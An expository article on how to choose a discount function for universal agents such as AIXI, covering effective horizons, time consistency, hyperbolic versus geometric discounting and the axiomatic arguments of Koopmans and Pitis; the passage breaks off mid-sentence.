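# Choosing a discount function for a universal agent

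## Universal agents, rewards and discount functions

A universal agent is an idealised decision-maker that must learn to earn reward in any environment from a very large class, usually all environments that a computer program could simulate. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No machine could compute AIXI, but researchers prove theorems about it to find out what a general learner could achieve at best. Such an agent may act forever, in which case the sum of its rewards may be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount function, which assigns a weight to each time step so that the weighted total is finite. The weights also determine how much reward the agent will give up now for later reward, and the theory of universal agents does not specify which weights to use.

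### The agent and its environment

The set-up comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step t, the agent takes an action a_t and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

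A policy maps every possible history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An environment maps every history, together with the action just taken, to probabilities over the next percept. A policy and an environment together assign a probability to every possible sequence of actions and percepts, so the expected reward at any step, such as step 500, is well defined.

Most work in reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. Leike notes that most Atari video games fit this assumption if the last four frames are treated as a single observation. Universal agents can't rely on it, because in their environments the next percept may depend on the entire history. For example, a door may open at step 10,000 only because the agent pressed a certain button at step 3. The same situation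 may also never occur twice.

Environments may also contain traps, which are situations that an agent can enter but not leave and that permanently lower its reward. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives losing an arm as an everyday example of an irreversible event. Traps make trial and error dangerous because an agent may only be able to learn that an action is ruinous by taking it.

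The model also keeps the agent outside its environment, and the two interact only through actions and percepts. This fits a chess program better than a robot, whose computer is part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation, but researchers have worked out most of the theory of discounting for universal agents in the older model.

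### AIXI in outline

An agent that knew its environment would face only the planning problem of finding the policy with the highest expected reward. AIXI does not know its environment, so it treats every computable environment as a hypothesis. (Hutter's formal class is slightly larger, which matters for questions of computability.) Each environment ν starts with a weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. Each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a thousand. The lengths depend on the programming language, or formally on the choice of universal Turing machine.

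The weighted average of all these environments is also an environment, the mixture ξ. After each percept, the agent applies Bayes's rule by multiplying each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the percept, then rescaling the weights. A deterministic environment that predicted a different percept has weight zero from then on. AIXI then takes the first action of a policy with the highest expected discounted reward in the updated mixture, and repeats the calculation at the next step.

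AIXI can explore without an explicit rule to do so. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that it tries unfamiliar actions when it expects the knowledge gained to bring enough reward later. The discount function determines how much later rewards count, so it affects what AIXI learns as well as how it uses that knowledge.

### From an endless sum to a finite value

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the total over a thousand steps is at most a thousand, but the total over infinitely many steps can be infinite. A policy that earns 1 at every step has an infinite total, and so does a policy that earns 1 at every tenth step and 0 otherwise. The two policies therefore rank equally by total reward, even though the first earns about ten times as much over any long stretch.

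Leike defines a discount function as a sequence of non-negative weights γ_1, γ_2, γ_3, … that is summable, meaning its sum is finite. The agent multiplies the reward at each step t by γ_t and adds up the results. Since no reward exceeds 1, this total cannot exceed the sum of the weights. The weights may rise for a while, or be zero after some step, but they must approach zero in the long run.

Two further quantities recur throughout the subject. The remaining weight at step t is the sum of all weights from that step onwards:

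Γ_t = γ_t + γ_(t+1) + γ_(t+2) + …

The normalised value of a policy, given the history before step t, is the expected weighted reward still to come, divided by the remaining weight:

V = (1/Γ_t) · E[ γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + … ]

This is a weighted average of future rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1 as the rewards do. A value of 0.7 is as good for the agent as a reward of 0.7 at every future step. Without the division, values would shrink as the agent aged simply because the remaining weights would have a smaller sum. Under the weights γ_t = 0.99^t, the best possible future would have a value of 99 at step 1 and about 0.004 at step 1,000. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, so only the ratios between weights matter and the division changes no decision.

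The normalised value is a weighted average of the current reward and the value of everything afterwards, with weight γ_t/Γ_t on the current reward. For γ_t = 0.99^t this weight is 1% at every step, whereas for γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)) it is 1/(t+1), which falls from one half at step 1 to 1% at step 99.

The effective horizon measures how far ahead the weight reaches. For a small fraction ε, it is the least number of steps h after which no more than that fraction of the remaining weight is left:

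H_t(ε) = the smallest h with Γ_(t+h)/Γ_t ≤ ε

Leike proves that an agent that ignores all rewards beyond this horizon misjudges the normalised value of a policy by at most ε in any environment. The horizon therefore measures the agent's foresight. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of universal agents, describes it as the distance the agent can plan ahead while still taking into account all but a fraction ε of the available return.

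These definitions usually come with three assumptions: rewards lie between 0 and 1, the sets of possible actions and percepts are finite, and a computer program can calculate the discount function. The first is a mild restriction, since one can rescale any bounded rewards to this range without changing which policies are best. The third matters only for results about what a machine could compute.

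The first two, together with summability, guarantee that every environment has an optimal policy, one that no other policy beats after any history. Lattimore and Hutter prove a theorem of this kind. With finitely many actions and percepts, only finitely many deterministic policies differ within the first n steps, and summability makes the total weight of all later steps as small as one likes when n is large enough. Comparing finitely many plans therefore gets the agent arbitrarily close to the best value, and a limiting argument yields a policy that attains it. With infinitely many actions, an optimal policy might not exist. For example, if action n gave a reward of 1 − 1/n, every action would have a better one after it.

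### The candidates

The table lists the summable sequences that come up most often in work on universal agents, nearly all from the tables of Hutter and Leike. Its last two columns give H_t(1/2), the number of steps that hold half of the remaining weight, for agents of age 100 and 10,000.

| Discount | Weight γ_t | Remaining weight Γ_t | Effective horizon H_t(ε) | Half the weight, age 100 | Half the weight, age 10,000 |
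|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − t + 1 | (1 − ε)(m − t + 1) | 9,951 steps (m = 20,000) | 5,001 steps |
| Geometric | γ^t, with 0 < γ < 1 | γ^t/(1 − γ) | ln(1/ε)/ln(1/γ) | 69 steps (γ = 0.99) | 69 steps |
| Subgeometric | e^(−√t)/√t | about 2e^(−√t) | about 2√t·ln(1/ε) + (ln ε)² | about 15 steps | about 140 steps |
| Quadratic | 1/(t(t+1)) | 1/t | (1/ε − 1)t | 100 steps | 10,000 steps |
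| Power | t^(−β), with β > 1 | about t^(1−β)/(β − 1) | about (ε^(−1/(β−1)) − 1)t | about 300 steps (β = 1.5) | about 30,000 steps |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(t ln²t), from t = 2 | about 1/ln t | about t^(1/ε) − t | about 10,000 steps | about 100 million steps |

Horizons are whole numbers, so exact values round up. In the subgeometric row, Leike prints √t, but the remaining weight in the same row gives 2√t, so the table above uses 2√t.

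Geometric discounting is the common choice in reinforcement learning. Its effective horizon does not depend on t. Half of the remaining weight lies within ln 2/ln(1/γ) steps, which is 14 steps for γ = 0.95 and 69 for γ = 0.99. Hutter remarks that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. This is a fair rule of thumb, but the cut-off is soft, since 36% of the weight lies beyond the twentieth step and covering 99% of it takes 90 steps.

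Under the quadratic discount, by contrast, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. At age t, half of the remaining weight lies within the next t steps and 99% within the next 99t, so the half-weight horizon is 10 steps at age 10 and 10,000 steps at age 10,000. Other power discounts also have horizons proportional to age, with a factor that grows as β approaches 1. The near-harmonic discount has a half-weight horizon that grows faster, roughly as the square of age. Its weights only just have a finite sum, while the harmonic weights 1/t do not have one. With a finite lifetime, the horizon instead shrinks as the end approaches.

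All of these functions give each date a weight that stays the same as the agent ages. But under hyperbolic discounting, which is common in economics, and constant-horizon discounting, which is common in game-playing programs, the relative weights of two dates can change as the dates draw nearer.

Agents with different discount functions can choose differently even if they hold the same beliefs about the environment and maximise expected discounted reward without error. Suppose that an environment offers the agent either a reward of 1/2 at every step, or nothing for 50 steps and then a reward of 1 at every step. The first option has a normalised value of 1/2. The second has a value of Γ_(t+50)/Γ_t, the fraction of the remaining discount weight that lies beyond the wait, so the agent should wait if this fraction is more than half. With γ = 0.95 the second option has a value of 0.08, and the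 agent refuses it at every age. With γ = 0.99 the value is 0.61, and the agent always accepts. Under the quadratic discount, the agent refuses before age 50 and accepts after it. The near-harmonic agent starts accepting before age 10, and the subgeometric agent at about age 1,280. An agent with a finite lifetime accepts as long as more than 100 steps remain.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a "nearly parameter-free" account of general intelligence. The discount function is one of the remaining parameters, and recent papers often choose it by convention. Meulemans and colleagues define value with a geometric discount without arguing for it. Kim and Lee (2026) do the same in the main text of *A Model-Free Universal AI* and consider other discount sequences in an appendix. Genewein and colleagues state that the trade-off between near and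 distant reward has no unique optimal solution when a task has no fixed end, so someone must choose a discounting scheme.

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) had already described the choice of horizon as "the only significant arbitrariness" in the model. It leaves open whether the choice is of marginal importance or a central problem for any system that plans. The discount function is part of the definition of a universal agent, and agents with different discount functions act differently on the same evidence. The question is whether there are good reasons to prefer one discount function to another, and whether those reasons hold for every agent or only for agents with particular goals.

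## Time consistency: which discounts let an agent keep to its plans

One reason to reject a discount function would be that an agent using it keeps abandoning its own plans. Suppose an agent divides the value of every payment by one plus the delay in days. It prefers $100 today, which it values at 100, to $110 tomorrow, which it values at 55. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since 110/32 is about 3.44 and 100/31 is about 3.23.

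These preferences do not contradict each other, because they concern different pairs of dates. But suppose the agent plans to wait for the $110 and reapplies the same formula each morning. On day 21, when the payments are nine and ten days away, it values both at 10. From day 22 it prefers the $100, and on day 30 it takes the $100, although only time has passed. Lattimore and Hutter note that many people do the same. They choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, then change their minds when the 30 days are up.

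No geometric discount produces this reversal. A payment of $100 after n days is worth 100γ^n now, and $110 a day later is worth 110γ^(n+1). The agent prefers the larger payment if 1.1γ is greater than 1, or γ is above about 0.909. This condition doesn't depend on n, so a geometric agent, whether patient or impatient, has the same preference at every delay.

Economists and psychologists call weights of the form 1/(1 + κ × delay) hyperbolic. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that such weights describe the choices of people, monkeys, rats and pigeons better than geometric ones do. Hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so an agent that may live forever needs a slightly steeper version, such as the same expression raised to a power just above 1.

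### A list of weights for each age

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, let the weights of a discount function change as the agent ages. They write d^k_t for the weight that an agent of age k gives to the reward at step t. The weights for one age form a list, the discount vector, and the lists for all ages, set side by side, form the discount matrix. Discounting is stationary if d^k_t depends only on the delay t − k, so that every age uses the same list shifted along. (Lattimore and Hutter's word for this is "sliding".)

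Discounting is time-consistent if, in every environment, the policies that are best under the weights an agent uses at one age are also best under the weights it uses at any other age, for the steps still ahead at both ages. The definition compares the two sets of weights at the same history, so an agent can drop a plan because it has learned something, as AIXI does all the time, without being inconsistent.

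| Discount | Weight at age k of a reward at step t | Stationary? | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant horizon H | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | Yes | No |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | Yes | No |
| Geometric | γ^(t−k), or equivalently γ^t | Yes | Yes |
| Finite lifetime m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | No | Yes |
| Power | t^(−β) | No | Yes |

### Postponing forever

A time-inconsistent agent can end up with no reward at all. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent chooses at each step n whether to stop and collect a reward of n/(n+1) or continue and receive nothing at that step. The reward for stopping rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. Once the agent stops, all later rewards are zero.

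An agent with a constant horizon of two steps cares equally about the current reward and the next one and ignores the rest. At step 1 it can stop for a reward of 1/2 or wait and get 2/3 at step 2, so it continues, intending to stop at step 2. At step 2 it can stop for 2/3 or wait and get 3/4, so it continues again. It does the same at every later step, and earns nothing because it never stops.

An agent with geometric discounting gains by waiting at step n only if γ is greater than 1 − 1/(n+1)². This threshold approaches 1 as n grows, so for any γ below 1 the agent eventually stops. With γ = 0.95 it stops at step 4 and collects 0.8, and with γ = 0.999 it stops at step 31 and collects 0.97. In both cases it stops at the step it had chosen at step 1.

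Other summable sequences of calendar weights also give a best time to stop, because the weighted reward shrinks towards zero. An agent with the quadratic discount stops at once and takes 1/2. Consistency ensures the agent carries out its plan, but the plan may still be short-sighted.

Many game-playing programs use a constant horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter remark that serious time inconsistency seems rare in them, presumably because few games have rewards that keep improving as the player waits.

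Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated an agent that endlessly postponed pursuing a large reward. The agent knew its environment, so ignorance did not cause the postponement. It could take a reward of 4 at any step, or forgo it for six steps to earn 1,000. Under hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1.8, the agent planned at each of 200 steps to take the small reward once more and then pursue the large one. It collected 792, while a policy of always pursuing the large reward earned 33,000.

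In the experiment, none of the ten other values of κ tested between 1 and 3 led to an inconsistent action, and neither did the geometric discounts or the one power discount. An inconsistent discount function does harm only where the environment offers a choice near the point where the agent's preference flips.

### Which discounts are consistent

Lattimore and Hutter's main theorem identifies all the consistent cases. Discounting is time-consistent if and only if, for every age k, there is a positive number α_k such that

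d^k_t = α_k · d^1_t for every step t ≥ k.

The agent must therefore use one fixed sequence of weights throughout its life, apart from rescaling. Using such a sequence is enough for time consistency because rescaling never changes the ranking of policies, so the same policies are best at every age.

For the other direction, suppose the weights at age k are not a rescaling of the weights at age 1. Then there are two future steps, t₁ and a later t₂, whose relative weight differs between the two ages. (A separate argument covers weights of zero.) Let p be the weight of t₂ divided by the weight of t₁ at age 1, let q be the same ratio at age k, and let r be a number between p and q. Suppose the agent must choose, at step k, between a reward of r at t₁ and a reward of 1 at t₂. At each age, it prefers the earlier reward if r is greater than the ratio at that age. Since r lies between p and q, the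 agent prefers different rewards at the two ages, so the discounting is inconsistent. If r exceeds 1, dividing both rewards by r brings them back into the permitted range.

The opening example is a case of this proof. For the payments on days 30 and 31, the discount ratio is 31/32, or 0.97, on day 0 and 1/2 on day 30. The payment ratio, 100/110, or 0.91, lies between them.

Stationary discounting is time-consistent only if it is geometric. Under stationary discounting, a reward's weight depends only on its delay k, so it can be written w(k). A reward at step t has a delay of t − 1 at age 1 and t − 2 at age 2. Consistency between these two ages requires w(t−2) = α₂ · w(t−1) for every t from 2 onwards. Each weight is therefore the previous one multiplied by the constant 1/α₂, so the weights are geometric with γ = 1/α₂. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*,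 proved the original version of this famous economic result, for an agent that plans its consumption in continuous time.

### What Strotz's result leaves open

Every fixed sequence of calendar weights is time-consistent, including a finite lifetime, a power discount, or a sequence that gives extra weight to every seventh step. Geometric discounting is the only consistent choice if the discount must also depend on the delay alone (stationarity). Writers often omit this condition and state that only geometric discounting is consistent. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes this statement, which is correct in its setting because it defines a discount function as a function of the delay alone. An argument from consistency to geometric discounting therefore needs a separate reason to want stationarity.

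Even the hyperbolic curve is consistent if the agent doesn't restart it. If the agent in the opening example keeps its weights from day 0, then on day 30 it still multiplies the two payments by 1/31 and 1/32, so it waits for the $110 as planned. It has also become more patient, since a day's delay now reduces a payment's value by about 3%, compared with 50% on day 0.

A natural way to read a hyperbolic discount curve is as uncertainty about survival. Fedus and colleagues, following an argument by Sozou, suppose that an agent faces a constant risk of dying before it can collect its reward, but does not know how large the risk is. For a certain spread of initial beliefs about the risk, the chance of surviving t days is 1/(1 + kt), which is the hyperbolic curve. With k = 1, the agent at first gives itself a one-half chance of surviving the next day. After it has survived 30 days, Bayes's rule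 puts its chance of surviving one more day at 31/32, so it waits for the $110. Restarting the curve on day 30 would return that chance to one-half, ignoring the evidence from the days it has survived.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, tested whether people whose preferences depend on the delay also break their plans. He asked students to choose between a payment (of $10 or $100) and a slightly different one a week later. They chose once with the earlier payment due immediately and once with it due in four weeks, then chose again four weeks later. Of the 117 students in his analysis of the main experiment, more than half were time-consistent, but a quarter of these had given answers that depended on the delay. About half of the inconsistent students had given answers that did not depend on it. A reversal like the one in the opening example is therefore a poor guide to whether a person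 will change plans later.

### Small inconsistencies

Rounding errors make almost any discounting on a real computer slightly inconsistent, so it matters whether small inconsistencies do only small damage. Lattimore and Hutter prove that they do. They measure the damage by regret, using the weights of age 1 throughout. Regret is the value of the policy that is best by those weights, minus the value of what happens when the agent follows its current weights at every age. For any ε above zero,

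regret ≤ ε + Δ(1,2) + Δ(2,3) + … + Δ(t−1,t).

Here Δ(k,k+1) is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights at ages k and k+1, over all steps from k+1 onwards, and t is the first step from which no policy has an expected total reward above ε, using the weights at age 1.

The theorem also covers agents that cannot search far ahead. Suppose an agent has a fixed sequence of calendar weights, but at each age ignores everything more than N steps ahead. Its weights at successive ages then differ only at the step that has just come within range. The regret is at most the sum of roughly N weights just beyond the first N steps. For γ_t = 0.99^t and N = 500, that is about 0.65, out of a total weight of 99.

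The bound doesn't usefully limit regret when the inconsistencies are large. For the agent with a two-step horizon it equals 2, which is the most that any agent counting only two rewards could lose. Lattimore and Hutter also construct cases in which the regret comes very close to the bound, so it can't be made much tighter in general. The bound also depends on the scale of the weights. Geometric weights written as γ^(t−k) differ from one age to the next, although the differences never change a decision, so one should rescale the lists to match as closely as possible before applying the theorem.

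### Future selves as players in a game

An agent with inconsistent discounting might know that its preferences will change. Skalse and Abate illustrate its options with a person considering joining a gym. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit at the step after that is 30. The person weights each reward by 1/(1 + delay). Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than staying at home for 0. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

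A *resolute* agent joins and exercises because it keeps to its original preferences. A *naive* agent joins but then goes home, having paid for nothing. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it would not exercise, so it never joins. Under geometric discounting all three behave alike, but under other stationary discounting there is no single answer to which policy is best.

The sophisticated agent reasons as if it were playing a game against its later selves. Lattimore and Hutter treat each age as a separate player, who chooses one action and judges the outcome by that age's weights. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player, at any history, could do better by changing only its own action. If the game ends after a fixed number of steps, one can find such a policy by working backwards from the last player. Lattimore and Hutter show that an equilibrium also exists if the game never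 ends. They cut off all rewards after step n, find an equilibrium for each n, and show that a subsequence of these policies converges to an equilibrium of the full game as n grows.

There may be more than one equilibrium. The stopping problem with a two-step horizon has exactly two. In one, the agent stops at any odd step, so it stops immediately and earns 1/2. In the other, it stops at any even step, so it stops at step 2 and earns 2/3. The first player prefers the second equilibrium, but the player at step 2 would rather switch to the odd-step equilibrium, which gives 3/4 at step 3, and the player at step 3 would rather switch back. If the player at each step may choose the equilibrium, the agent again postpones forever. Lattimore and Hutter regard the lack of a unique solution as a further reason to use consistent discounting. A player also needs to know the exact weights of all later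 ages.

Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, point out that an equilibrium without randomisation may not exist even when the environment has finitely many states. This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, in which the action can depend on the whole history, including the date. When the action can depend only on the current state, the agent may be unable to follow a policy such as stopping at even steps, and may need to randomise.

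Cao and Wang prove that a randomised equilibrium exists in a broad class of problems, but finding one can be hard. The method they study starts with a guess about how the agent's later selves will act, computes a response, and uses that response as the next guess. The method converges quickly when the agent discounts the future steeply enough. In a two-state example with weaker discounting, it can alternate between two policies indefinitely, even though the equilibrium is unique.

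### Consistent hyperbolic discounting in practice

Restarting the hyperbolic curve at every step also seems to affect how well agents learn. A hyperbolic curve is a weighted average of geometric curves with different values of γ. Fedus and colleagues used this to build a learning agent that estimates how good each action is under several values of γ and averages the estimates. Their agent applies the average as if each step were the first, so its discounting is stationary and time-inconsistent.

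*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) instead fixes the discount curve to the start of the episode. The agent receives the step number as an input, as the theory in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) requires. At step t it multiplies the original weight of each geometric component by γ^t and rescales the weights, so components with high γ come to dominate and the agent becomes more patient as the episode goes on. In the terms of the gym example, the agent is resolute because it pursues the plan that is best under its initial weights.

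The paper is mainly about attitudes to risk, but its largest experiment isolates the effect of discounting. Moghimi and colleagues trained risk-neutral agents on 50 Atari video games, with three runs per game, and compared the agents' average rewards.

| Compared with | Games in which the consistent agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent of Fedus and colleagues | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
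| The same agent, with the step number as an input | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Geometric agent, γ = 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |
| Agent that learns all ten values of γ but acts on the largest | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |

The mean improvement over the agent of Fedus and colleagues was 39.9%, but it fell to 15.7% when that agent also received the step number. The second comparison is the fairer test of consistency because both agents have the same information. The consistent agent also looks further ahead late in an episode, which may explain some of the remaining gap whether or not keeping to a plan helps in itself. The agent that always acts on the largest γ is a partial check on this, but it did not receive the step number.

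This approach also has a problem with an infinite future, because the usual methods for computing values rely on the ratio of each weight to the one before staying below some fixed number less than 1. With κ = 1, the ratio for hyperbolic weights rises from 1/2 at the first step to 10/11 at the tenth, and it approaches 1. Moghimi and colleagues therefore cap the ratio, which makes the discounting geometric from some step onwards.

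### Is a change of plan a mistake?

The agent in the opening example takes the $100 on day 30 because it then values the $110 at only 55. This choice is better by its day-30 weights but worse by its day-0 weights. Calling the choice irrational assumes that the earlier weights should override the later ones, and someone who doubts that rationality requires consistency won't accept that assumption.

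The agent that postpones forever is open to a stronger criticism. It could collect at least 1/2 at any step but gets nothing, so it does badly by the weights of every age. Trade can have the same effect. Suppose the agent in the opening example owns a claim to $100 on day 30. On day 0 it would pay up to 21 cents to exchange this for $110 on day 31. On day 30 it would pay up to $45 to exchange it back. It would then have its original claim and have paid two fees.

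In both cases, however, the agent loses because it misjudges how it will act later. A sophisticated agent would foresee the second exchange and refuse to pay for the first. In the stopping problem, it would follow one of the equilibria and collect something, provided that its later selves followed the same one. It still cannot use any plan that its later selves would not carry out. In the gym example, it gets 0 where a resolute agent gets 1, but this is a loss only under the discount weights of the first step.

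Some apparent changes of preference are harmless. In the blog post *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but not one every day. This person wants wine today but not in ten days, because they will have had some the day before. When the tenth day comes, they still don't want it, so their preference about that day has not changed. In a universal agent, such preferences belong in the rewards, which may depend on the whole history. Schwarz grants that consistency has some intuitive appeal, but he is not fully convinced that inconsistency is irrational.

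An agent with non-geometric discounting must give up either consistency or stationarity, and its choices may not show which it ought to keep. Millner and Heal reach a similar conclusion about societies whose members discount at different rates in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*. They argue that the members' observed preferences do not settle whether the society's preferences should be consistent or should stay the same relative to the present, though the second option is often problematic.

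The designer of an artificial agent has a more practical reason to want consistency. The designer chooses the weights before the first step. If those weights express what the designer wants, any later departure from the plan is a loss by the designer's standard, whether or not it is irrational for the agent. This reason supports every fixed sequence of weights equally, not just the geometric discount.

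## The case for geometric discounting, premise by premise

Consistency alone cannot justify the geometric discount, because every other fixed sequence of weights is consistent too. The further premise needed could be that a one-step delay should matter equally however distant it is, or that the agent runs the same risk of dying at every step. Another argument is convenience, since geometric weights simplify both planning and learning.

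### Samuelson's simplifying assumption

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the geometric formula in 1937. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that Samuelson's main aim was to measure the utility of income. He imagined a person who receives a sum of money, spends it over a fixed period and earns interest on whatever remains. He assumed the person maximises the total utility of spending, with the utility at time t weighted by e^(−πt), the continuous-time version of γ^t. If the interest rate is higher than π, the person spends more later in the period. How much more depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to them, so an observer who knows both rates can infer the utility function from the spending pattern.

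Samuelson kept the discount rate π constant "for simplicity". He noticed that a person with a constant rate would make the same decisions if they discounted afresh from each moment. But he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of this kind, and he did not offer the formula as a standard of rationality.

### Koopmans's axioms

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, derived impatience from simpler conditions on preferences. He considered someone who ranks endless programmes of consumption. For a universal agent, the programmes are endless sequences of rewards, and his conditions are roughly these:

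1. Continuity: a small enough change to a sequence changes its utility only slightly.
2. Sensitivity: the reward at the first step makes a difference to the utility of at least some sequences.
3. No complementarity: the ranking of first rewards does not depend on what follows them, and the ranking of what follows does not depend on the first reward.
4. Stationarity: if two sequences start with the same reward, deleting that reward and moving everything else one step earlier does not change which sequence is better.
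5. Extremes: there is a best sequence and a worst one.

Koopmans proved that these conditions imply impatience for broad classes of programmes. Deriving a sum with a constant discount factor also requires assuming that the agent's willingness to trade today's reward for tomorrow's does not depend on any later reward. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) gives a clean version of this result.

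Independence between steps makes the utility of a sequence a sum of separate terms, v₁(r₁) + v₂(r₂) + v₃(r₃) + …. Putting the same reward in front of every sequence moves each original reward back one place, so the agent ranks the delayed sequences by v₂(r₁) + v₃(r₂) + …. By stationarity, this ranking must match the original one. Two sums of this kind give the same ranking only if one is a multiple of the other, apart from added constants. So a single number ρ satisfies v₂ = ρv₁, v₃ = ρv₂, and so on, which gives the weights 1, ρ, ρ², ….

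For example, suppose an agent whose utility equals its reward is indifferent between a reward of 0.9 at step 1 and a reward of 1 at step 2. Stationarity implies that it is also indifferent between 0.9 at step 2 and 1 at step 3, so a reward of 1 at step 3 is worth 0.81 at step 1.

The discount factor must be less than 1. Otherwise a permanent rise in reward that started at step 1,000,000 would count for at least as much as one that started today. Bleichrodt and colleagues rule this out by requiring that changes far enough in the future do not reverse a preference. They also correct a flaw in Koopmans's analysis. He applied his conditions to every conceivable programme, which unintentionally implied that utility is bounded. The flaw does not matter here because a universal agent's rewards are bounded anyway.

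### Why should a delay always matter equally?

Most of Koopmans's conditions hold for a universal agent by construction. Its value is a weighted sum of rewards, and if one experience spoils or improves another, the rewards can reflect that. The argument for a constant discount factor therefore depends almost entirely on stationarity.

Koopmans's condition is that, at any single age, postponing two options by the same amount of time doesn't change the agent's preference between them. It is better called shift-invariance here, because an agent can satisfy it without satisfying the stationarity defined earlier, and vice versa. Stationarity requires the agent to use the same list of weights at every age, shifted to start at the present.

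| Discount | Shift-invariant at each age? | Same list at every age? | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, restarted at every step | No | Yes | No |
| Quadratic, with fixed calendar weights | No | No | Yes |
| Geometric, with γ = 0.9 before age 100 and 0.99 afterwards | Yes | No | No |

Any two of these properties imply the third. Millner and Heal point out that shift-invariance and an unchanging list together imply consistency, but consistency alone implies neither. A consistent agent can therefore reject the geometric discount by rejecting shift-invariance.

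The usual reason to accept this premise is that dates seem arbitrary. If two agents have the same beliefs and prospects, it is odd for one to wait and the other to refuse merely because one started earlier. But if dates should carry no weight at all, geometric discounting is also objectionable, because a geometric agent values a reward at step 10 more than an equal reward at step 20. To single out geometric discounting, a principle against arbitrary dates must allow the agent to care about how long a delay lasts but not about when it occurs.

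In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2021), the philosopher Craig Callender constructs the best case he can for exponential discounting, the continuous form of geometric discounting. The case rests on a principle of non-arbitrariness and an argument that other discounters do worse by their own standards. He then rejects it and argues that non-exponential discounting is often rational and can be more rational than exponential discounting. Schwarz likewise lists stationarity among the more questionable implications of the standard model.

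Lattimore and Hutter let the discount depend on age partly because people tend to become less short-sighted as they grow older. This doesn't show that an agent should do the same, but it is hard to see what mistake such people make. They also mention that geometric weights model a fixed interest rate. That is a good reason to discount money, which people can lend, but a universal agent cannot lend its rewards.

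Koopmans's programmes contain no uncertainty, but a universal agent is uncertain about almost everything. Bastianello and Faro (2019), in *Time discounting under uncertainty*, extend his approach to programmes whose outcomes depend on unknown facts. They show that a strengthened stationarity condition characterises the agents that maximise expected utility with a constant discount factor. The case for geometric discounting therefore still needs the disputed stationarity premise when outcomes are uncertain.

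### Axioms for an agent that acts

Koopmans's agent compares finished sequences, but an agent in reinforcement learning chooses actions and must plan for several possible results. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from preferences between prospects. A prospect consists of a state, which describes the agent's current situation, and a policy to follow from there. His seven axioms are, in plain words:

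1. The agent never prefers each of two prospects to the other.
2. If it does not prefer A to B, or B to C, then it does not prefer A to C.
3. Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, does not reverse a preference between them.
4. No prospect is so good or so bad that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.
5. Differences between policies do not matter if they could never affect what happens.
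6. The agent ranks its future policies the same way before and after taking its next action.
7. What a policy does in the first n steps determines its value ever more closely as n grows.

The first four are standard axioms for choice under risk, and they imply that the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function U. Now fix a state s and an action a. The agent can rank the policies it might follow afterwards by the utility of the whole prospect, or by the expected utility from the next state onwards. Axiom 6 requires the two rankings to agree. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier, so

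U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)],

where Π is the later policy and s′ the next state. (This Γ is a one-step discount factor, not the remaining weight Γ_t.) The constant R acts as a reward and the multiplier Γ as a discount factor. No axiom requires Γ to be the same for different states and actions.

Pitis illustrates the difference with an agent that walks forever along one of three parallel paths on a cliff. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. The agent can jump down a level but cannot climb back, and Pitis also assigns utilities to four plans that involve jumping. With γ fixed at 0.9, choosing a reward for each move to match the utilities of the low path and these four plans gives the high path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, which puts them in the wrong order. He proves that this happens for every fixed γ below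 1, although the original utilities satisfy all seven axioms.

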